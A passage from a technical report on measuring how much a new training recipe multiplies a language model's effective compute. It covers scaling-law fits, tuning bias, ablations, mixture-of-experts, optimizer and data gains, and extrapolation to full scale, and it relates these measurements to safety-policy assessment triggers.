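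Counting all the arithmetic brought the exponent down to 0.71. Kaplan had left out the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out undercounts compute by about 10% in the study's larger models and about 90% in its smallest, which changes the curve's slope. In a comparison of two recipes, much of this error cancels if both have the same vocabulary, but not if the new recipe has a larger one.

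Porian and colleagues brought the exponent to 0.60 by shortening the warmup, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was more than the best token count for some small models. Porian and colleagues made the warmup proportional to model size.

Hoffmann's team had instead blamed Kaplan's failure to match the gradual lowering of the learning rate after warmup to the length of each run. Correcting this moved the exponent only to 0.57. Tuning the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting for each model size brought it to 0.50, even with the learning rate held constant after warmup.

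The learning-rate schedule matters more for K than this history suggests, since K depends on the loss itself. In the same experiments, lowering the learning rate reduced the loss substantially, and the benefit grew with compute. If the laboratory lowers the rate in one ladder but not the other, the schedule's effect will look like part of the recipe's gain. The laboratory also has to let every run finish its schedule before measuring the loss. Running a full schedule separately for each budget roughly doubled the compute needed for a ladder, from 1.5 × 10^20 to 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP.

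Kaplan's curve of loss against compute seemed sound throughout. Long warmup and large batches had made the small models' losses too high, and leaving a layer out of the count had made their compute too low. These errors nearly cancelled, so the flawed curve almost matched the corrected one. A smooth, plausible curve is therefore weak evidence that the ladder's models were trained and measured correctly.

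*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traced part of the disagreement to embedding parameters, the table that converts each token into numbers. Kaplan had not counted them, and they make up a large share of a small model. Kaplan had also fitted the loss without a floor, which gave an exponent of 0.057, while the Chinchilla curve, which includes a floor, has an exponent of 0.178. The paper recommends counting all parameters and all compute, and including a floor. Refits by Li and colleagues partly support these recommendations. Leaving embeddings out of the model size changed the fitted law on one of two datasets, and the change was larger at larger scales. Leaving them out of the compute count made little difference on either dataset.

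*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested Chinchilla's practical advice against various changes to the original analysis and found it robust. This helps people choosing a model size more than people estimating K, because a moderately wrong split between size and data raises the loss only slightly, while a moderate error in the loss changes K a lot.

### Tuning the old recipe as well as the new

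Researchers spend their time on the new recipe, so the old one enters the comparison with settings that nobody has checked at small scale. If this raises the old recipe's reducible loss by 3% throughout the ladder, or 0.015 at 10^21 FLOP, the estimate of m is too high by a factor of 1.03^10, or 1.34. That gives an m of 2.5 instead of 1.86, and a K of 5.0. If the new recipe is the badly tuned one, the estimates fall to 1.4 for m and 2.8 for K. The second error is worse for a safety policy because K no longer looks close to the trigger.

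Research on optimizers shows how common the problem is. Developers of new optimizers have often reported that theirs train a model 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW, the standard optimizer. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) tested ten optimizers at four model sizes, with careful tuning for each. The speedups over a well-tuned AdamW were smaller than claimed and shrank with model size, to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. The ranking of two optimizers could also reverse during a run as the learning rate fell, so a comparison made halfway through could favor the one that ended up worse.

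Using a single learning rate for the whole ladder doesn't solve this. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the best rate for models of 12 million parameters was four times the best rate for models of 1 billion, and fixing one rate for all sizes changed the fitted law markedly. The direction of the error in m depends on which models have bad settings. If only the smallest old models have them, the old curve looks too steep, and extrapolating it makes the old recipe look better at full size than it is, which lowers K.

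Fair tuning takes about as much compute as the ladder itself. Porian and colleagues spent 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP on their sweep, though they judged afterwards that models of up to 57 million parameters would have been enough, using about a fourteenth of the compute. Their results also suggest checking the tuning by testing whether the fitted curve predicts the loss of a larger model. The tuned ladder's losses followed a power law with a floor, and a larger model trained later, at about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, fell on the predicted curve. The fits to their less carefully tuned ladders extrapolated poorly.

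A recipe includes its settings, so if the baseline model was trained with a poor learning rate, a perfectly tuned old ladder describes a better recipe than the one that produced the baseline. If the baseline's actual loss is higher than the old curve predicts, and the floor does not explain the gap, the successor's real lead over the baseline is larger than the lead estimated from the ladders.

### Putting an interval on the estimate

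The usual way to get an interval is the bootstrap, which refits the curves to resampled runs. If the old ladder has 20 runs, the laboratory draws 20 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the new ladder, fits both curves again and recalculates m and K. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 90% of the K values form a 90% interval.

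Each refit has to run to completion. Hoffmann's team reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues resampled their reconstructed runs 4,000 times and got an interval about 50 times wider. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original program stopped early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. Every refit ended near its starting point, so the agreement among them was not evidence of a precise estimate.

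Resampling also works badly on a very short ladder. With four runs, about a third of the draws contain fewer than three different budgets, too few to determine E, A and α. Magic screens each proposed recipe change with three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute. This is a sensible way to sort ideas, but a three-parameter curve would pass through all three points exactly, leaving no residuals from which to estimate the error.

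For a short ladder, the laboratory can instead measure the noise directly by training a few of the small models several times with different random seeds. It notes how much their losses vary, adds random errors of that size to all the losses and refits. Porian and colleagues used a similar method for their estimates of the best model size. The method requires repeated runs, which many ladders lack. In the four ladders that Mlodozeniec and Frei studied, each point was a single run.

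In the running example, suppose each ladder has eight runs, the noise in each run is 1% of reducible loss, and the floor and exponent are known exactly. The height of each curve is then uncertain by about 0.35%, the gap between them by 0.5%, and m by 5%. The 90% interval for K runs from 3.4 to just over 4, so it already includes the trigger. Having to estimate the floor and exponent too makes the interval wider.

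Resampling captures only the random variation between individual runs. If the old recipe is badly tuned in every run, every resample contains the same bias, and the interval will be narrow and wrong. A laboratory should therefore also repeat the fit with several plausible floors and without the smallest models, and report the full range of results. For the three-parameter curve, Mlodozeniec and Frei offer an algorithm that finds the highest and lowest predictions among all nearly optimal fits. In their example, finding each prediction took under a minute.

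### Meta's comparison for Muse Spark

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) reports a result from this kind of experiment. Muse Spark is the first model from Meta's new Superintelligence Labs, which had spent nine months rebuilding the company's pretraining. To evaluate the new recipe, the team fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and compared the training FLOP needed to reach a specific level of performance. Meta reported that the new recipe matched its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with "over an order of magnitude less compute".

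In the notation used here, m is above 10. The text of the announcement doesn't include the fitted formula, the exponent, the sizes of the small models, the test or metric, the level of performance or an uncertainty interval. It's also unclear whether Meta trained a second ladder with the old recipe or compared the new curve with the finished Maverick. If Meta used only the finished model as the baseline, anything that went wrong in that one training run would count as a gain for the new recipe.

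Outsiders also cannot calculate K from m, because they don't know the ratio of training compute. *Life After Llama*, a news item on the release, reports that Meta did not disclose the parameter count, architecture or training data, among other details. Still, if m is at least 10 at full size, Muse Spark's effective compute would exceed a trigger set at four times Maverick's, unless Meta trained Muse Spark with less than 40% of Maverick's compute.

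Magic published much more about its comparison, including the FLOP count of every model, the losses, and the rules for removing test documents from its training data. It too compared a fitted curve with other companies' finished models, and it gave no intervals. Its multiple over DeepSeek V4 Pro was 48 on private code, 45 on research papers and 127 on mathematical reasoning. Its multiples over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra were 47, 35 and 15, in the same order. Since the multiple can vary this much with the test text, Meta's figure is hard to interpret without knowing what text the company measured it on.

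## Combining architecture, optimizer and data gains

A new recipe usually changes the architecture, the optimizer and the data at once. A laboratory can estimate the joint effect by measuring all the changes together against the old recipe, or by measuring each change alone and multiplying the gains. The two estimates can differ by enough to move K across a trigger.

### Measuring the bundle or multiplying the parts

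With the budgets used earlier, one ladder takes about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Measuring the bundle takes two ladders, however many changes the recipe contains. Measuring ten changes separately takes eleven, which is still only about 0.6% of the successor's training compute. Testing every combination of the ten changes is impractical because it would take 1,024 ladders, which would use more compute than training the assessed model did.

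Multiplying the separate gains is attractive because the figures often exist already. Researchers tend to test each proposed change on small models before accepting it, so a laboratory can have a rough estimate of the combined gain months before it settles the final recipe. The separate figures also show where the gain came from. Measuring the changes as a bundle has to wait for the final recipe and gives only a single number. Meta measured Muse Spark's recipe this way, covering architecture, optimization and data curation, and its announcement gives no breakdown.

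Suppose the successor in the running example has a new architecture, a new optimizer and a new data mixture. An ablation is an experiment that changes one component and leaves the rest alone. The laboratory can run one by adding a single change to the old recipe or by removing a single change from the new recipe.

| Change | Gain when added to the old recipe | Gain lost when removed from the new recipe |
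|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| Optimizer | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| Data | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| Product | 2.36 | 1.72 |
| K from the product | 4.7 | 3.4 |

The bundle's m is 1.86, so K is 3.7. Neither product matches it, and one of them is above the trigger, although every entry in the table could be a correct measurement. The optimizer's gain depends on the rest of the recipe, falling from 1.25 when nothing else is new to 1.10 when everything else is.

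Multiplying the individual gains gives the combined gain if the laboratory tests each change on top of all the changes it has already accepted. Here the steps would be 1.35 for the architecture, 1.06 for the optimizer and 1.30 for the data. But the test errors accumulate instead of averaging out, because laboratories keep the changes that looked good. Suppose each test has a typical error of 5%, and a laboratory adopts twenty useless changes that each tested well by chance. Their average apparent gain is about 4%, so together they look like a 2.2-fold improvement.

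### The measured gap

Gundlach and colleagues tested directly whether the gains multiply. They changed one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and tried at least three learning rates for each variant. They then compared how much compute the variants needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer) | 1.17 |
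| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding (how the model represents word order) | 1.44 |
| Normalizing a layer's inputs instead of its outputs | 1.87 |
| Simpler normalization formula | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |

Each separate gain is below 2x. The team then built an older-style transformer by reverting the activation function, position encoding, normalization and schedule together. The product of the separate gains implied that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as this one, but the measured figure was 1.33. When the step from an LSTM to the older transformer is included, the predicted gain was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

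The larger pair of numbers adds little evidence, because the LSTM step contributes a factor of about 6 to both the prediction and the measurement. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from the same four reverted components. The size of the gap also depends on which curves are used. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from fitted scaling curves, while individual training curves, apparently the basis for the separate gains, give 2.7 and 5.9. With the individual curves, the four changes together fall short of the product of their separate gains by a factor of 1.3 rather than 2.7. The scale is also tiny, since a transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 with about 10^15 FLOP.

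In a second experiment, *pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) paired each of seven public model recipes with each of seven public text collections, with one recipe and one collection for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better models gave a 3.7-fold gain and six years of better data gave a 12-fold gain. Multiplying the two gives 44-fold, but the measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the period.

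Patel and Han nonetheless describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variance in benchmark scores. The two findings are compatible because the 88% figure covers benchmark scores across all 49 combinations, while K is measured in compute and depends on only one combination, the newest recipe with the newest data.

These experiments don't support a standard discount for overlap when multiplying separate gains. In logarithms, the measured gain was 23% of the predicted gain for the four transformer changes (78% on the other reading), 67% with the LSTM step included, and 72% for models and data. Applied to the running example's product of 2.36, these discounts give a K from 2.4 to 3.9, which is below the trigger. The undiscounted K of 4.7 is above it, so applying any of these discounts would by itself determine whether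 the laboratory runs the full tests.

### Why gains overlap and when they reinforce each other

Gains overlap when two changes fix the same problem. For example, a second data filter has less junk left to remove than the first one did. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar overlap between Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole, and Hyperball, a wrapper for any optimizer that holds the overall size of each matrix fixed. The results come from a public benchmark that counts the training steps needed to reach a set loss. Adding Hyperball to Adam cut the run from 5,625 steps to 4,875. Adding it to Muon left the run at 3,325 steps and lowered the loss by only 0.0008, whereas multiplying the gains would have predicted about 2,900 steps.

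Gundlach and colleagues suggest another explanation for the gap in their own results. Putting one old component back into a modern recipe can do more damage than restoring all the old components, so the ablation exaggerates the new component's contribution. Similarly, a Model T engine would probably do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the parts around it don't fit.

This explanation implies that a laboratory that tests each upgrade separately on the old recipe and multiplies the gains could get a K that is too low and skip an assessment it should have run. For two changes, the product of the gains from adding each change to the old recipe, times the product of the gains from removing each from the new one, equals m² exactly, so if one product is above m, the other must be below it. With more changes, this holds only approximately. Ablations that start from the new recipe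 and overshoot, like the transformer ones, therefore suggest that the changes reinforce each other, and that adding them one at a time to the old recipe would have given too low an estimate.

Some changes depend on others. Adam helps transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers. Hyperball relies on normalization layers, which let a network compensate for the fixed norm of its weight matrices, so its gain might vanish in an architecture without them. Mixture-of-experts models prefer larger training batches than dense models, and optimizers like Muon have a larger advantage over other optimizers at large batch sizes, so mixture-of-experts and Muon might reinforce each other, though that is a guess.

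### Architecture: mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model runs only some of its parallel sub-networks, called experts, on each token, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters on every token. Estimates of the resulting compute gain differ widely. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed published comparisons and put the gain at a factor of 2 or less. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates a factor of about 7 from the training speedup of one early design, the Switch Transformer. It also cites a later model that matched a dense one with 40% of the compute, a gain of 2.5.

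Much of the spread makes sense once one treats the gain as a function of the design. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, did this at the Chinese company Ant Group with more than 300 models. They first worked out the best learning rate, batch size and balance of size and data for dense and mixture-of-experts models separately. Then they varied the design, fitted loss curves, and divided the dense model's compute by the mixture-of-experts model's compute at equal loss. In the notation used here, their fitted law is

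m = (A + 0.0163)^(−x), with

x = 0.0761 log₁₀ C + 0.117 log₂ G − 0.0167 (log₂ G)² − 1.23.

A is the share of experts active on each token, C is training compute, and G measures how finely the design divides its experts (twice the model's width divided by the width of one expert). With A = 3.1%, G = 12 and C = 10^22 FLOP, x is 0.65 and m is 7.2. The gain rises with compute, so this figure applies only at that compute budget.

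The team checked the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens, a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model that used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters on each token. The second took about a seventh of the compute. Their final losses differed by about 0.01. On the running example's old curve at 10^22 FLOP, even this small gap corresponds to a factor of about 1.3 in compute, so the check is compatible with any gain from about 5.6 to 9. The mixture-of-experts model had a slightly higher benchmark average, 45.5 against 44.0, but it scored 35.7 against 48.0 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. A laboratory that cared mainly about that kind of reasoning would get a much lower multiplier from the same two models.

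Tian and colleagues varied one design choice at a time and assumed that the effects were largely independent. They acknowledge that this could miss interactions, so multiplying gains can also be inaccurate within a single component.

Mixture-of-experts models also tend to use chips less efficiently. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares four training runs. Up to about 10^22 FLOP, a design with few active parameters had an advantage over another per operation, but the comparison changed after adjusting for how much of the chips' peak speed each run achieved. The per-operation comparison is the relevant one for K, which counts operations. A laboratory that calculates FLOP from chip-hours has to use each run's own utilization, or it will overcount the slower design's operations.

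### Optimizers

The main danger in comparing optimizers, as with whole recipes, is unequal tuning. In the original *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues found that adjusting only the learning rate in an AdamW setup that many papers had copied made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast, which is as large as the gain many new optimizers had claimed over that setup. Copying settings from one optimizer to another doesn't make the comparison fair either, because the best settings can differ. For example, the best value for weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters during training, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW.

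Giving both optimizers the same number of trials helps, but the number has to be large enough. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, tried 23 settings each for AdamW and Muon on two small language models and two image tasks. With the chosen settings, Muon's test loss on the language models was 4.8% and 7.0% lower for the same data. They then simulated smaller searches by drawing settings at random from the 23. With one draw, Muon's results (averaged over the training run) were 13.7% worse than its best, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With ten draws, the gaps fell to 0.7% and 0.1%. A laboratory that tries only a few settings would therefore tend to underestimate both Muon's gain and m.

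An optimizer's measured gain depends on whether the comparison is made at equal tokens or equal training time. In the same experiment, AdamW did better than Muon on both language models at equal training time, because the optimizer step took more than half of Muon's running time. Akhtar and colleagues used tiny models and an unoptimized implementation, and Wen, Hall and colleagues cite earlier work that cut the overhead of such optimizers to below 10%. Even so, an overhead close to 10% would cancel a 1.1-fold saving in tokens when the gain is measured in training time. The usual compute formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, leaves out the optimizer's arithmetic.

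Wen, Dang and colleagues convert an optimizer's lower loss into a multiplier. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models with AdamW on four amounts of data and fitted a curve of loss against tokens. They then used the curve to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match each other optimizer's final loss. Because all the models are the same size, the ratio of AdamW's tokens to the other optimizer's is also the ratio of compute. This multiplier was about 1.1 for Muon alone and 1.2 to 1.3 for Muon with Hyperball. If switching to Muon with Hyperball were the successor's only change, K would be between 2.4 and 2.6.

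On the step-counting benchmark, Muon's advantage over AdamW looks much larger, at 5,625 / 3,325, or 1.7. But the AdamW entry was a single run, while the Muon entry was tuned. The 1.7 and 1.1 estimates also come from different models and data, so tuning may explain only part of the gap between them.

Rescaling the optimizers' updates to the same typical size can replace a separate learning-rate search for each optimizer, and it takes less compute. One learning rate then has roughly the same effect for all of them. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) used this method in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*. In their tests at Nvidia, Muon and a similar optimizer, SOAP, consistently beat AdamW on models with billions of parameters and trillions of training tokens.

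### Data

A new data mixture makes held-out loss hard to interpret, because each body of text has its own loss floor and scaling slope. If the laboratory tests each model on text held out from that model's own training data, the model with the more predictable text has the lower loss, whether or not it is more capable. Testing both models on the same fixed text is better, but it favors the model whose training data more closely resemble that text. The running example's m of 1.86 came from held-out loss, so with a new mixture the laboratory should check it against benchmark results.

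Researchers who study data usually compare benchmark accuracy instead. For example, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from Apple, ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark training questions and by default keeps the top tenth of the text. The researchers trained over 500 models with 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP on different selections. For each selection, they fitted loss as a function of compute and accuracy as a function of loss, then combined the two fits into a curve of accuracy against compute. The horizontal distance between two of these curves is the data multiplier.

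The new filter's gain was 4.7 over unfiltered text and 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline, a strong public dataset that other researchers had already filtered. K should use the gain over whatever data the assessed model was trained on. If that was something like DCLM-Baseline, and data were the only change, K would be 4.2. Using the gain over unfiltered text would give 9.4.

Data gains depend heavily on the test. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports average multipliers of 1.27 to 2.42 for its filter, depending on the comparison dataset, but as much as 3.7 on one story-completion benchmark. In Patel and Han's experiment, the Pile dataset did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Their benchmark consists mostly of fairly easy multiple-choice questions in everyday English, while the Pile includes medical papers, computer code and legal opinions. A laboratory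 worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons would care a great deal about some of that text, but a general benchmark could make data containing it look worse.

### A working procedure

The official estimate should come from measuring all the changes together, because the successor is trained with all of them at once. Separate ablations are still worth running as a check on that estimate.

1. Choose the test before seeing any results. If the data have changed, include benchmarks close to the dangers of concern, and remove the test documents from both training sets.
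2. Measure m for the two complete recipes with equally tuned ladders. This is the figure that goes into K.
3. At one budget, such as 10^21 FLOP, take each major change out of the new recipe, retune, and convert the difference in performance into compute with the fitted curve. Then add each change to the old recipe and do the same. Three changes make six variants, which cost 6 × 10^21 FLOP before tuning.
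4. Compare the bundle with the two products. In the running example, 1.86 lies between 1.72 and 2.36, which is a normal result for overlapping gains. A bundle of 3.0 with the same ablations could mean that the changes reinforce each other, but it could also mean that test documents leaked into the new data or that the old ladder trained badly.
5. Look for odd results among the single changes. If removing a change makes no difference, someone may have forgotten to switch it on. If a new optimizer seems to be worth 2, the old one is probably badly tuned.
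6. Fix any fault and measure the bundle again, instead of correcting m by the size of the ablation result.

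## Whether a gain measured on small models holds at full size

The ladders in the running example stop at 10^22 FLOP, and training the successor took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 2,000 times as much. A ladder that reached full size would take as much compute as the model itself. The estimate of 3.7 for K therefore assumes that the gain of 1.86 measured on small models stays the same over a 2,000-fold increase in compute.

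### The multiplier as a function of compute

Let m(C) be the recipe multiplier for a new-recipe model trained with C FLOP: how many times C the old recipe would need to reach the same loss. If the two scaling curves share a floor, setting their reducible losses equal gives

m(C) = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α_old) × C^(α_new/α_old − 1).

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is constant. The gain grows with compute if the new recipe's curve is steeper and shrinks if it is flatter. If the old recipe's loss levels off above the successor's, no amount of compute lets the old recipe match the successor, so m(C) has no finite value.

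Suppose the new recipe's exponent is 0.105 instead of 0.10 and everything else is unchanged. With C in units of 10^21 FLOP, m(C) is 1.86 × C^0.05, which rises by 12% for every tenfold increase in compute. The table gives K for a successor with twice the baseline's compute.

| Baseline's training compute (FLOP) | K if α_new = 0.095 | K if α_new = 0.100 | K if α_new = 0.105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
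| 10^21 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| 10^23 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 10^25 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 6.1 |

The three cases are almost the same at 10^21 FLOP, but at 10^25 FLOP the successor is far above a fourfold trigger in the case with the steeper curve and below it in the other two.

### Why a ladder can miss the difference

Within the ladder's range, curves with exponents of 0.100 and 0.105 are hard to tell apart. If the fit can adjust their heights, they differ by at most 1.7% of the reducible loss, which is about 0.006 at 10^22 FLOP. If the laboratory knows the floor exactly and does one run per budget, each with random noise of 1% of reducible loss, a test at the 90% level would miss the difference in exponents about four times in ten.

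Using two runs per budget, or eight per ladder, improves the estimate but still leaves a wide range. If the exponents are in fact equal, the 90% interval for K at full size is 2.6 to 5.4. With the exponents known in advance, the same eight runs gave 3.4 to 4.0, so nearly all of the extra width comes from not knowing the exponents.

Assuming the wrong floor can also create a trend. In the noise-free example with equal exponents, assuming a floor of 1.80 instead of 1.70 gives fitted exponents of 0.122 and 0.124. Extrapolating both curves then raises K from 3.7 to 4.4, while assuming a floor of 1.60 lowers it to 3.3.

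Some researchers calculate a multiplier at each compute budget instead of fitting a curve. They join the old recipe's losses with straight lines and find the compute at which the line reaches the new model's loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes this method for optimizers, and *LeRoPE* (2026) uses it for a new way of encoding word order. Both extend the last line segment beyond the largest budget.

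In the running example, where the true gain is 1.86 everywhere, this gives 1.96 at the three lower rungs and 1.70 at the top one. The lower figures are too high because the real curve lies below the straight line between rungs, and the top figure is too low because the real curve flattens past the last rung while the line keeps falling. A laboratory could easily mistake the drop from 1.96 to 1.70 for a shrinking gain. These figures use a logarithmic compute axis, which *LeRoPE* adopted to reduce the overestimate. On a linear axis, with rungs a factor of ten apart, the 1.96 would be 3.6.

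Poor tuning can also change the slope of the curves. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. With 4 randomly chosen hyperparameter settings per size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models were the hardest to tune. About 8% of settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

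Too little tuning hurts the smallest models in a scaling ladder most, so if the new recipe's ladder is under-tuned, its gain can appear to grow with model size. Lourie and colleagues recommend using small experiments mainly to learn how a change behaves as models grow, because extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

### Gains that grow

Of the gains that grow with scale, the best measured is the one from LSTMs to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues found a scaling exponent of 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM. The transformer's compute multiplier over the LSTM therefore grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute, which is why it rose from 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 to 29 at a reducible loss of 2.5.

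The models had only 1.6 to 29 million parameters, though, and the largest runs used around 10^17 FLOP. To estimate the gain at the scale of 2023, the team extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude further. Together with the other advances they considered, this gave a total gain of 3,360-fold over an LSTM. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also found little published guidance on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Although the experiment is good evidence that the gain grows with scale, it gives a poor estimate of the gain at full scale.

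Gains from most later transformer improvements looked constant by comparison. The same team's early-style transformer, which lacked four newer components, had an exponent of 0.089 against 0.093 for the modern one, and they treated the two as nearly identical. That is reasonable over the range they tested, but if the difference persisted from 10^16 to 10^25 FLOP, it would multiply the gain by about 2.5 (2.0 to 3.2, allowing for rounding in the exponents). One of the four components is the modern position of the normalization layers, and Lourie and colleagues found that its advantage grows with model size.

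*Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) gives a more recent example of an apparently constant gain, comparing a new architecture with a mixture-of-experts transformer. The fitted exponents agreed to three digits, and the multiplier stayed between 1.13 and 1.29 at four scales with no trend, although that much scatter can hide a slow change with scale.

A gain can also grow without any change to the model's components. Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data works about as well as Chinchilla's on small models and much worse on large ones. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the difference, assuming the original Chinchilla fit is correct. By this formula, the gain from switching to Chinchilla's rule is 1.0 for a Kaplan-style model of 10^19 FLOP, 3.4 at 10^22 and 46 at 10^25. At 10^25 FLOP, Kaplan's rule would give the model 6.4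 trillion parameters and only 260 billion training tokens. A ladder that followed each recipe's own rule and stopped at 10^20 FLOP would show a gain of only 1.2. Giving every rung the full-size model's ratio of tokens to parameters avoids this underestimate.

Sanderson and colleagues call an advance "compute-dependent" if it helps little or even does harm at a baseline level of compute but gives a large benefit at a higher one, and "compute-independent" if it gives similar gains at both. They classify the transformer and mixture-of-experts as compute-dependent, and rotary position encoding and layer normalization as compute-independent.

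Their estimate for the transformer, a gain of 20 to 50, comes from the translation results in the 2017 paper that introduced it. On English to German, the smaller transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and the best rival took 7.7 × 10^19, a ratio of 23. On English to French, the larger transformer took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and performed about as well as a group of models that had taken 1.2 × 10^21, a ratio of 52. Because these results compare finished systems, they are little help in working out how the gain changes with compute.

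The team also trained small language models at two sizes. The compute-independent changes together gave a gain of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and brought the larger one roughly level with the baseline. This is consistent with a gain that grows with scale, but neither model was large enough to show a net benefit. The team calls mixture-of-experts compute-dependent partly because it needs large clusters of chips, a requirement that doesn't affect K.

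Tian and colleagues provide stronger evidence on mixture-of-experts, with a fitted law that includes a term for compute. For the design discussed earlier, with 3.1% of experts active, the law gives a gain of 4.6 at 10^20 FLOP and 7.2 at 10^22. Extending it to 10^25 gives 14.5, so a laboratory that measured the gain at 10^22 and assumed it was constant would underestimate K by half. But they fitted the law to runs of at most 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and their large test supports it only up to about 10^22.

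A 2022 study had found instead that the advantage of mixture-of-experts faded in larger models. Tian and colleagues attribute this to training every model on the same fixed dataset. Mixture-of-experts models do best with fewer active parameters and more training tokens than dense ones, so the large ones probably had too little data. Whether an advantage grows or shrinks with model size can therefore depend on how the experimenters scaled up.

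### Optimizer gains that shrink, or seem to

In the tests by Wen, Hall, Ma and Liang, the best optimizers' advantage over AdamW fell from a factor of 1.4 at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 at 1.2 billion. A scaling law fitted to their runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, or about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which would put m below 1. The best optimizers' advantage also grew with the amount of data for a given model size, so m depends on how a laboratory divides additional compute between model size and data, as well as on the total amount.

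Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspected that the larger models had poor settings. They tuned each optimizer on a model of 190 million parameters and used scaling rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for models of up to 1.4 billion. Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer called Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW throughout. The gain quickly disappeared when they left the settings unchanged as models grew. Muon's gain also fell below 1.1 times at 1.4 billion parameters when they scaled its settings with a rule that works well for AdamW.

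They tested their settings on the larger models by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay, and these changes never helped. Wen and his co-authors had also predicted settings for their largest models from smaller ones, but they fully checked them only for AdamW, at one data budget. There, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. On the running example's old curve, a 0.003 difference in loss corresponds to about a 5% difference in compute at that scale, or half of a 1.1-fold gain.

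Poor scaling of the settings could therefore plausibly explain much of the decline. This isn't proven, because the two teams used different data and batch sizes, and Qiu and colleagues tested only about 20 tokens per parameter in their main comparison. Neither team's experiments went much beyond 10^21 FLOP.

K depends on the settings the successor actually used. If its developers scaled them badly, the gain really did shrink in that model, even if the optimizer could have done better. The new recipe's ladder should therefore follow the same rules as the full-size run, even if those rules were poor. If the optimizer were the only change to the recipe, K would be 2.8 if the gain stayed at 1.4, and 2 if it had vanished.

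### Predictions tested on larger runs

The Marin Community tested extrapolation for a single recipe with Delphi, its open set of models. Before training the largest model, which took 10^23 FLOP, it published a forecast of the model's final loss based on runs that used at most 1/300 of the compute. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

*Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for Delphi's seven largest runs, which used 10^21 to 10^23 FLOP. The developers' forecast had an average error of 0.018, compared with 0.149 for an ordinary Chinchilla formula fitted to the smaller runs. On the running example's old curve at 10^22 FLOP, an error of 0.018 corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in compute, and 0.149 to a factor of more than 20. When a laboratory compares two recipes, errors that affect both curves equally will partly cancel.

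Testing a predicted multiplier requires training two recipes at large scale. Merrill, Li and colleagues (*Olmo Hybrid*, 2026) ran such a test at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Their new architecture replaces three quarters of a transformer's attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry a fixed-size memory from token to token. They trained ladders of models in seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with five amounts of data for each size.

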